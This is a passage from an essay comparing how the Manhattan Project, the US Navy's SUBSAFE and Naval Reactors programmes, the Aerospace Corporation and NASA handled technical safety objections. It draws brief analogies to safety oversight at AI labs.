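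Wigner wanted more work on a reactor that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, in case the Hanford design failed. DuPont argued that this would divert effort from Hanford. In August 1943 Groves ordered hearings, gave the committee 33 questions to answer, and let the physicists air their wider grievances about the company. The committee recommended two heavy-water reactors, with larger ones possible later. Groves approved only a small experimental one. Wigner had threatened to resign, but he stayed after receiving a proper hearing, even though he lost most of the argument.

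### Accidental chain reactions at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge also had plants for separating uranium-235, the form of uranium the project needed for its other bomb. The Army told people only what their jobs required. Many of the plants' staff did not know what the uranium was for, and few understood that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described how the laboratory discovered the danger of an explosion at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected at first because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. During the visit, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way.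 They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

The Army had considered this. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Feynman said that a chain reaction in water needed less than a tenth of the amount a bomb needed, perhaps only a hundredth. The radiation from such a reaction could kill everyone nearby, though the reaction would not destroy a city.

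The staff at Oak Ridge could not have raised the concern, the first of the four stages, because they did not know the danger existed. According to Feynman, the Army first responded to Segrè's question by complaining that the visit had upset people.

Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe quantities and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. For example, workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall, where each stack could contribute to a reaction in the other. The remedies were fairly simple: add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions, and keep the boxes further apart.

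Oppenheimer had no authority over Oak Ridge. He told Feynman which technical staff had to attend the meeting and to say, if they were missing, that Los Alamos "cannot accept the responsibility" for the plant's safety. They came, but a colonel wanted Feynman to give them rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules safely unless they understood them, and repeated Oppenheimer's warning. The colonel thought about it for a few minutes and let him explain everything.

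The warning worked a little like a certifier's refusal to sign. Los Alamos could not order changes, but if the colonel had ignored the warning, he would have been running the plant over the recorded objection of the project's leading experts. The Army would also have lost badly needed uranium in an accident.

Feynman was a famous storyteller looking back thirty years, and his account probably makes Oak Ridge look more ignorant than it was. The designers of a separate uranium plant there seem to have recognised the danger early and planned for it as well as they could. Segrè found the problem by luck while visiting about measurements, and he might not have gone if Oak Ridge's measurements had been accurate.

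### Fallout from the Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the project tested a plutonium bomb at Trinity, a desert site in New Mexico. Planners had at first worried mainly about the blast. That spring two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, worked out that the explosion would lift soil into the air and drop it many miles downwind as radioactive dust. Hirschfelder later wrote that few people believed them, but nobody dared to ignore the possibility.

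The project's doctors took the risk from radiation seriously. James Nolan, an Army doctor at Los Alamos, helped draw up a plan for monitoring radiation and evacuating residents, and took it to Groves in June. Groves feared that an evacuation would reveal the secret project. According to Nolan, Groves asked him whether he was some kind of propagandist for the Hearst newspapers.

The doctors still got much of what they wanted. On the day of the test, monitors with radiation meters drove the roads around the site, and 160 soldiers waited to the north with vehicles for an evacuation. Groves had warned the governor of New Mexico that martial law might be necessary. The Army also wanted the radiation measurements in case residents sued.

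The doctors could not get the residents informed before the test or for a long time after it, and they had little influence over its date. Groves wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. Rain could bring the dust down in dangerous concentrations, but it delayed the test by only an hour and a half.

The monitors found their highest readings about 20 miles to the north-east, in an area they believed was empty. They later discovered a family living nearby. The Army evacuated nobody and told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, reported to Groves that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test take place at least 150 miles from any population.

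The doctors' concern changed the preparations, but not the location or the secrecy. Groves could weigh the risk to ranchers against the schedule without asking them, and no one involved in the decision represented them.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, some of the Chicago scientists began to question whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan. Leo Szilard, who had helped start American work on atomic weapons in 1939, tried to see the president in May. The White House sent him instead to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Szilard failed to persuade him.

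In June a committee of seven Chicago scientists under James Franck wrote the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons and set off an arms race. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington with Compton, who had invited the laboratory's opinions. They could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left the report at his office. Compton attached a note criticising it for leaving out the lives the bomb might save by ending the war quickly.

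Stimson's staff referred the question of a demonstration to a panel of four scientists: Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. It also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Babcock recalled Fermi telling him that the project had considered a demonstration but had no bombs to spare. The question therefore received a reasoned answer, but Stimson probably did not read the report, and the scientists who wrote it seem to have received no formal reply.

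Szilard then wrote a petition to the president. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard also sent copies of an earlier draft to Los Alamos, where the physicist Edward Teller consulted Oppenheimer and decided not to circulate it.

The petition had to reach Truman through the organisation whose work its signers questioned. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it on 24 July to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols forwarded it to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army ordered its air force to use the bombs as soon as they were ready. Groves kept it until 1 August, then had it delivered to Stimson's office, where an aide filed it. Truman was still in Europe and apparently never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

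Compton had also ordered a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory. The most popular option, with 69 votes, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Another 39 chose a demonstration in the United States, and 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The leading option was ambiguous, since some voters may have pictured an explosion over empty land and others an attack on a military target. Compton told Nichols that he preferred it too, and Groves could read it as support for the existing plan.

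### Which concerns got through

One reading of these events is that project leaders acted on concerns that helped the project succeed and ignored objections to its purpose. The spare tubes and the warning to Oak Ridge both protected the supply of bomb material and led to changes. Szilard's petition, which would have delayed the bomb's use, was filed away. The fallout plan also fits this reading, since Groves accepted the parts that did not threaten secrecy or the schedule.

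Other cases fit less well. Wigner wanted the heavy-water reactor as insurance for the project, and Groves turned most of it down. Groves did agree to move the pilot reactor, which protected people near Chicago but lost the project two months of practice. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a concern that could have ended the project. His colleagues did not dismiss him as disloyal, and Hans Bethe did the calculation and concluded that it could not happen.

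The technical concerns that succeeded were also easier to check and act on. Physicists could check them by calculation or measurement, but nobody could test in advance whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The remedies required only a week's delay for the tubes, and some cadmium and floor space at Oak Ridge. DuPont or Groves could carry them out, whereas the decision to use the bomb belonged to the president and his advisers.

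Timing also mattered. Babcock and Wheeler got their answer just before the shield blocks shipped. The Franck Report reached Washington after Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and the petition reached Stimson's office a week after the order to use it.

High rank helped get a moral objection delivered but not accepted. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the Navy and a member of Stimson's committee, wrote a memo on 27 June saying that the United States should give Japan some warning about the bomb. It reached Stimson within days. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms, roughly as Szilard's petition had asked, but they did so for their own reasons and did not mention the bomb. Even if Groves had forwarded the petition immediately, Truman might well have made the same decision.

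## Technical authorities that could refuse: the US submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation

Oppenheimer's warning led to changes at Oak Ridge only because a colonel decided to listen. Some later American programmes gave engineers a formal power to refuse. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with three organisations that had run dangerous technology for decades with few disasters: SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding; Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion; and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks rockets for the Air Force. Of the three, SUBSAFE divides authority most clearly. Naval Reactors puts nearly all of it under one admiral, and the Aerospace Corporation gives a verdict but has no veto.

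### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints across the submarine may have been substandard.

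The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice probably blocked the air pipes of the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine to the surface.

The shipyard had tested a sample of the joints on a "not-to-delay vessel basis", meaning inspections could not hold up the submarine. The tests revealed a serious problem, but the schedule limited further inspection.

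The Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it created SUBSAFE. Each submarine then had to stay within limits on depth and manoeuvres until it passed an independent certification. The programme aims only to keep seawater out and to make sure that a submarine can recover if some gets in. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and reactors.

### One waiver request under SUBSAFE

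SUBSAFE involves three parts of Naval Sea Systems Command, the organisation that designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. Programme managers control cost and schedule. The ship design directorate, which Sullivan headed, holds technical authority. A separate safety and quality office checks that everyone complies with the requirements.

Suppose a shipyard overhauling a submarine finds a seawater pipe with a wall slightly thinner than the specification requires. Replacing the pipe would take six weeks, and the Navy has already planned the submarine's next deployment.

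The programme manager cannot accept the defective pipe on their own authority. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), based on visits to the Navy's offices and shipyards, explains that programme managers must formally request any waiver from the technical authority. The Navy has delegated some small decisions to shipyards and field offices, within written limits, partly because its staff has shrunk. A trivial defect might therefore never reach headquarters, but this one falls outside the limits.

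The request goes to a warrant holder, a specialist whom the Navy has formally put in charge of one technical area and holds accountable for decisions in it. The warrant holder assesses the risk, discusses it with the programme manager and the safety office, and approves or refuses the waiver. Two options might be acceptable, such as replacing the pipe now or sailing with a depth limit and replacing it later. The programme manager can choose between them based on cost and schedule but cannot add a third that the technical authority has not accepted.

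If the programme manager still objects, the dispute goes to a meeting between the heads of the two directorates and then to the commander of Naval Sea Systems Command. For a submarine under construction, it can go to an assistant secretary of the Navy. A senior official can therefore overrule the technical authority, but the programme manager can't. In a second report on the Navy's methods, NASA (2003) found that the two sides settle the vast majority of cases without escalating them.

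The safety office then checks a planned sample of the work and its records, including test results, waivers and the signed forms for each weld. Sullivan told Congress that without such evidence the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however well it was done.

Finally, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the technical authority's representative and the safety office in the room. Any of them can stop the process until they have resolved a problem. The official must confirm that the group has discussed and resolved any dissent. If the submarine passes, it goes to sea for trials, then has a second review before it can operate without restrictions.

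The separation is incomplete. For a new submarine, the certifying official is also the executive to whom the programme managers report, so the person who signs has a stake in delivering on time. For submarines already in service, NASA found in 2002 that the programme managers and the safety office answered to the same admiral, though it judged that the office had kept its independence. Because everyone must agree, there are limits to what that shared boss can do without others knowing. The requirement to agree also protects the safety office's budget, because the Navy can't use an uncertified submarine as it wants to.

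### SUBSAFE's record

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, and by 2003 the Navy had never lost a submarine that did. However, Sullivan told Congress that the programme would probably not have prevented the Scorpion's loss.

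Chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall in losses, but the Navy changed much more than its lines of authority. Most of the submarines lost earlier were older diesel-powered boats. SUBSAFE also brought stricter design rules, better control of materials and regular audits, any of which could have saved submarines even if authority had been arranged differently.

The dates also make it hard to attribute the safety record to the three-way division. The Navy set up the independent safety office only in September 1985, after 22 years without losing a certified submarine. The technical requirements and audits date from 1963, so they more plausibly explain the early part of the record.

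The Navy created that office because it suspected that standards were slipping, and the audits and a senior review group confirmed it. The reviewers found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat requirements as goals. The loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. This episode is some of the best evidence for a separate checking office, since the office uncovered a problem before a submarine sank. It also shows that written requirements and people with the power to enforce them were not enough to keep standards high over two decades.

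Technical authority also depends on having enough experts, because a warrant holder without enough staff might have to rely on the programme manager's account of a problem such as a thin pipe. In the 1990s, the Navy went from buying five submarines a year to one every two years. By 1998 Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of only 300, and Sullivan was still worried in 2003 about whether the command could keep supervising the work properly.

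The Navy also tries to shape attitudes. At annual training, headquarters staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Designers and senior managers routinely go on sea trials, so some of the people who argue over a waiver may later dive in the submarine.

### Naval Reactors under one director

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. The organisation is responsible for every stage in the life of a naval reactor, from research and design to disposal. According to NASA's second report, it also manages its own budgets and schedules so that pressure from them doesn't affect reactor safety. SUBSAFE tries to do the same by keeping the programme manager out of the technical decision.

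The director of Naval Reactors is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest set term in the US military. The post belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and has in effect been shared this way since Rickover worked for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. The director has direct access to the secretary of the Navy. These arrangements probably make refusing easier, because a director can outlast many of the officials who want a reactor sooner, and neither department can treat the director as just another subordinate.

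The director hears about disagreements as part of ordinary work. For example, if an engineer at one of the programme's two government-owned laboratories wants to change a valve, the laboratory must reach its own recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. If anyone at the laboratory disagrees, the recommendation must include the objection and the reasons for rejecting it.

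An engineer at headquarters then drafts a reply and sends it to the specialists whose areas it affects. Each must be satisfied that the change works in their own field and makes sense overall. The director gets a copy on pink paper and can put the reply on hold. If the specialists and their superiors can't agree, those who object write a dissent, and the director considers both sides before deciding or ordering more analysis.

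When nobody objects, managers have a duty to examine the proposal critically themselves and to encourage opposing views. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision without hearing differing opinions. Asking for objections helps with the first stage of being heard, since a junior engineer may find it easier to answer such a request than to volunteer an objection.

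The director also hears about small problems. Field offices and contractors report to the director every two weeks, and ships report any departure from normal operation. In 1991 government auditors reviewed more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the programme's land-based reactors. Most were about minor matters such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. When people routinely report minor problems, they are less likely to keep quiet about a serious one out of embarrassment.

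The companies that run the laboratories recover their costs and earn a fixed fee, with no bonuses. DuPont had a similar arrangement at Hanford. Paying a fixed fee without bonuses fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to avoid strong bonus incentives when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

Naval Reactors has a safety section, but the section has no veto. Its head is one of 25 section heads at headquarters and manages no reactor system, so is under less pressure to trade technical requirements against cost. In a dispute, the section argues its case like any other, and the director decides. Every engineer is responsible for safety. Rickover believed that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual", and worried that otherwise nobody would be responsible when something went wrong. This is a serious objection to dividing authority, because when several people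 must approve a launch, each may rely on the others to find the fault.

By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The record is impressive, but it doesn't rule out some risk. If the true rate were one accident every 1,800 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 5,500. The figure also covers only reactor accidents, so it excludes the loss of Thresher, even though the reactor's shutdown left the submarine without propulsion.

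### The Aerospace Corporation's letter

The Aerospace Corporation is an outside certifier that the government set up in 1960 to give the Air Force independent engineering advice on space systems. It does not make rockets or compete for government contracts. In 2003 it employed about 3,450 people, including 2,400 scientists and engineers.

Before each launch, the Aerospace Corporation sends the Air Force a letter confirming that the rocket is ready. In *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson*, Johnson (2003), the vice-president who ran the company's launch operations, told Congress how it verifies this. Verification usually starts while engineers are still defining a rocket's requirements. The company's staff review thousands of components, procedures and test reports, and run their own computer models to check the manufacturer's results. Some staff work at the factory and the launch site.

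As the launch approaches, the engineers pass their recommendations up through the company's own management and brief its president. A separate review team, which reports to the Air Force commander, also briefs the president. The letter then states that the company has assessed and resolved all known technical issues and considers the remaining risks acceptable. After the flight, the engineers compare their predictions with data they collected independently, and use the results to prepare for the next launch.

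The commander holds a final review, asks the company's president whether to proceed, and hears from the manufacturer, the programme managers and several others. The commander then decides and can launch against the company's advice, so the letter is not a veto. But a commander who did so would have to explain why, and the explanation would look very bad if the rocket exploded.

Johnson told Congress that engineers must show the rocket is fit to fly. Nobody has to prove that an odd test result will cause a failure. This helps because an engineer who finds a strange vibration often can't say whether it matters.

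The Columbia board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches that the Aerospace Corporation had verified, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. If verification explained the whole difference, it would prevent about 12 failures per 100 launches. However, the rates alone don't show how much of the gap was luck. For example, one failure in 35 launches would give a rate of 2.9%, and a second would double it. The Air Force and commercial companies may also have used different rockets, carried different satellites and spent different amounts per launch. Rockets tend to fail more often on their first flights, so a commercial sector with more new designs would have a higher failure rate even if its checks were equally good.

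The company's history suggests that the letter was not enough by itself. It began sending these letters in the late 1970s, yet the Air Force suffered a series of launch failures in 1998 and 1999. An official review blamed poor engineering discipline, which became worse after the government cut its capacity for oversight too early, especially its engineering support. Johnson also blamed poor teamwork. The company then strengthened its verification process, and Johnson credited later successes to cooperation between the company, the Air Force and the manufacturers. Letters can continue after the staff who do the work behind them have gone, so an outsider could easily have missed the decline.

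### The Columbia board's argument

The board concluded that people who are not judged on cost and schedule should own technical requirements and decide on waivers. Programme managers have to care about money and deadlines, and the board thought they would gradually give up too much safety if they also controlled the requirements. It wanted an independent technical authority with an equal say, which NASA's shuttle programme did not have.

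The board wanted the engineers who set a requirement to also decide when to allow exceptions. Those engineers know why the requirement exists and have the standing to refuse before the work goes ahead. An independent office that only audits the work would not be enough under this argument.

The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told a congressional hearing in October 2003 that he did not want safety to depend on top managers stepping in at the last moment, SpaceNews reported. Senior managers were paying close attention to safety so soon after the accident, but Gehman expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 12 to 18 months.

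The kind of requirement matters as much as who owns it. NASA found that the Navy sets a minimum list of requirements that engineers can meet, so a waiver is an exception. NASA's requirements were often closer to goals, and its staff knew they would miss many of them. A technical authority in such a system would stop the programme if it refused every waiver, so it has to approve them routinely. An unusually dangerous request may then be hard to tell from the rest.

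### How well the comparisons support it

The board chose its three examples because they had good records. It did not look for organisations that had suffered disasters despite having equally independent technical authorities, so its comparison can't show how often this arrangement fails. Much of the evidence also comes from people describing their own organisations. Sullivan ran the technical authority he praised, and Johnson's company sold the verification he recommended.

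The Navy also had long experience. Naval Reactors had developed 27 reactor designs and put them into 210 ships. The specification for each new class of submarine builds on those for earlier classes, so a warrant holder usually knows how a thin pipe has performed before. Computer-controlled steering for the Virginia class was newer, and the Navy had no established way to certify the software. It formed a special team, which wrote ten rules for critical functions, and it sent others to learn from the aviation industry. The overarching rule was that software must never be able to take control of the submarine from the crew. Technical authority could still be useful, but the engineers first had to decide what to require. A frontier lab faces this problem more often, because each new model may be able to do things that no existing requirement covers.

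Naval reactors are also physically easier to keep safe, because they have large safety margins and tend to fail slowly, which gives operators time to respond. Shuttles and submarines can go from a fault to a disaster much faster. The shuttle had also spent only about three years in orbit in total, so its engineers had far less experience to learn from.

The Navy could also tolerate delays, because no rival seller would take its customers if a submarine arrived six weeks late. But tolerating delays was partly a choice, since the same Navy had not let inspections delay Thresher. The Navy also still faced pressure to cut costs. On the Virginia class, it and its contractors searched the requirements for ways to save money without weakening their intent.

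Naval Reactors is the hardest case to fit into the board's argument. The board wrote that both Navy programmes separated technical authority from programme management. A month earlier, NASA had concluded that Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, because Naval Reactors and the shuttle programme both settled most disputes within their own chain of command. The two descriptions are partly compatible. At Naval Reactors, the head of the relevant technical section leads on a technical question and consults the project officer, whereas in the shuttle programme the programme manager decided and consulted the engineers. But the technical heads and project officers at Naval Reactors all report to the same director, who is responsible for both safety and delivery.

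The record of Naval Reactors is therefore better evidence for strong technical control than for a split. That record also depends heavily on the director. The eight-year term protects a cautious director from a Navy that wants to move faster, but it would also protect a director who was too impatient. Few outsiders could correct such a director. The NRC and its advisory committee review new reactor designs, and congressional auditors occasionally examine the programme, but none of them takes part in daily decisions.

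## Safety staff funded by the programme they checked: NASA before and after Columbia

NASA already had safety offices at headquarters and at the centres that ran human spaceflight when the Columbia board cited SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that the agency did not work that way. The shuttle programme paid for most of the safety staff who checked it, and those staff were largely silent during Columbia's last flight.

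### How programmes came to pay for their own checks

In the early 1960s the human spaceflight programme funded NASA's headquarters office for reliability and quality. By 1963 the office no longer appeared on the organisation charts, and contractors and project managers looked after safety in their own projects.

In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Congress then required NASA to create separate safety offices at headquarters and at the human spaceflight centres. Congress also set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a nine-member committee that reviews and advises on NASA's safety work. The new offices had their own staff, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

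By the 1990s, NASA project managers in effect bought safety work from the local safety office. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that the managers decided how much to buy and could adapt the safety standards to suit their projects.

Suppose a programme manager who usually pays for 40 safety engineers needs money to replace a late component. The manager can free the money by paying for only 30, which breaks no rule. Even if nobody tells the remaining engineers to keep quiet, they have less time to run their own analyses, so they rely more on the programme's. The head of their office also knows that next year's budget depends on the same manager. Fixed salaries don't solve this, because the programme still controls the size of the office. An AI lab would have the same problem if each product team decided how much safety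 testing to pay for.

The Columbia board thought this left safety staff with two poor options. They could endorse the programme's analysis, or they could argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information.

### The night before the Challenger launch

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. On 27 January forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints.

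A presidential commission led by William Rogers later reconstructed that evening's conference call. Thiokol's engineers, including Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, advised against launching with the joints colder than 53°F. That was the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when a lot of soot had leaked past the seals. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, supported them.

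Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, pointing out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson went over the evidence again and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. Lund was the last to hold out, and he agreed to the launch after Mason told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat".

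When Thiokol rejoined the call, it recommended launching. Its representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, still objected and would not sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it in Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund gave the engineering judgement his job required, but Thiokol's structure did not protect that judgement, because he was also an executive of a company whose main customer was unhappy. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate that customer. Lund told the commission that the company had been put in the position of proving that the launch was unsafe, when it normally had to prove that a launch was safe.

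The objection also never reached the officials who made the final launch decision, because Marshall's managers did not pass it on. No system safety engineer took part in the call, as Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld note, so nobody on it had the job of taking the disagreement further.

A better-staffed safety office with its own analysts could have used existing data to compare flights with and without seal damage before the launch, which might have strengthened the engineers' case. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link to temperature. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found a strong pattern. All four flights with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

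### Why the 1986 reform fell short

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report to NASA's Administrator and have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency. The Commission said the office should have enough staff and be independent of the programmes. NASA created the office in July 1986, and it soon began studying shuttle faults, overtime and shortages of spare parts.

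However, the head of the office could set policy but not direct the safety staff who carried it out. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". The auditors found that NASA had concentrated on independence at headquarters, while safety offices at the centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Most of NASA's safety managers seemed to think central funding would fix this, but NASA did not adopt it.

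The 1990 audit is more useful than most criticism of NASA's structure because it predates the loss of Columbia by 13 years. The auditors could not show that central funding would prevent an accident, but they identified the same weakness that the Columbia board later described.

Attitudes to safety staff then hardened as budgets fell. A 1995 review called the shuttle mature and about as safe as the technology of the time allowed. It recommended cutting safety work and dismissed some of the people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations, including much of the responsibility for safety, to one contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA cut its own mandatory inspections by more than half and relied more on reviews and statistics. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel examined the change that year and found no unacceptable new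 risks.

After several close calls, NASA asked the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team to carry out another review in 1999. The team found that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, that the safety organisation was not independent enough, and that information did not pass easily up or down the hierarchy. The advisory panel may have been right about what it could see in 1996, since the effects of losing experienced staff took several years to appear.

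A programme can take over a safety check without abolishing it, as the shuttle programme did with one NASA review panel. NASA set up the panel in 1981 to examine newly discovered hazards, and its chair and members came from the safety offices. The shuttle programme asked to send some advisers, who became members after a few years. Some of them then took leading roles. By 2000 the programme ran the panel, supplied the chair and had more members on it than the safety offices did. Someone proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes, but NASA dropped the idea after an uproar. By then the panel could review only problems outside the shuttle's normal experience, which excluded familiar ones such as falling foam.

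NASA had also given one person jobs that should have gone to people who could check each other's work. This safety manager, at Johnson Space Center in Houston, represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. The manager advised the programme on safety and also organised the headquarters safety review before each launch, and so reviewed their own work. NASA's inspector general warned in 2001 about overlapping safety roles.

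The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. A waiver was reasonable for a part that NASA could neither redesign nor replace.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch pictures the next day (NASA, 2011). None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, so the engineers who studied the pictures wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

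Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one. In October 2002, a piece struck a booster after breaking off the same part of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia. The shuttle programme had classified every earlier loss of foam from that part as an "in-flight anomaly", but chose not to classify this one that way. It assigned further work on the problem, due after the next launch.

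The programme was also under heavy schedule pressure. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and gave employees a screensaver that counted down to that date. By December 2002 managers expected to miss the deadline by a month or two even if staff worked through holidays.

Linda Ham chaired the team managing Columbia's flight and had a senior role in preparing the next one. Most of her questions about the foam concerned the next launch. On 21 January she reread the argument managers had accepted for continuing to fly after the October foam strike, and wrote that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Ham had attended the meeting where they accepted it and had not challenged it.

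The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images, and at least eight other occasions when someone might have discovered the damage.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | Where the request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group studying the launch pictures | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale contacted the Defense Department, but Ham ended the inquiry |
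| Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin asked a military support office about images, and that inquiry ended too |
| Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson | Shack told him that the shuttle's managers were not asking for images |

Ham had heard that somebody wanted pictures and asked several senior managers who it was. None could identify an official requirement, so she stopped the inquiry without asking the damage team. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that Ham had not known about any of the three requests, and that a senior headquarters official had turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help.

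Under NASA's procedures, the damage team should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place under the programme's managers, but it never did. Its only clear instruction was to report by 24 January. Rocha sent his request up the engineering reporting line rather than to the people running the flight. After it was refused, he drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it to the managers.

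Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage using a computer model called Crater. Engineers had tested Crater against debris of about three cubic inches. This piece was perhaps 640 times larger, or 400 times by the board's later estimate. The contractor had just moved the work to engineers with less experience of the model. NASA had recognised that the move would add risk, but nobody consulted the experienced team in California. The damage team gave a 40-minute briefing, and managers then heard a three-minute version.

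The managers wanted evidence of danger before they would request images, but the team needed images to get that evidence. The board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Lund had said the same about the Challenger call.

Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but did little to challenge the analysis. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, discussed getting images with a safety manager at Johnson and with Bryan O'Connor, who ran the headquarters safety office. Both left the matter to the shuttle programme. Funding alone can't explain this, because O'Connor did not work for the programme. But headquarters had no separate team assessing the wing, so he would have had to overrule the programme with very little evidence.

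Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. It is uncertain whether images would have saved them. CBS News reported that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told senators that even the best spy satellites might not have shown the damage. Shuttle managers had assumed, without studying the question, that they could do nothing about a damaged wing. A later NASA study for the board found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been very difficult but possible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

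### The Independent Technical Authority

The board recommended an independent authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would own the technical requirements, decide on waivers, and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to fly. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. A programme with that power could make a problem look less urgent by reclassifying it, as had happened with the foam in October 2002.

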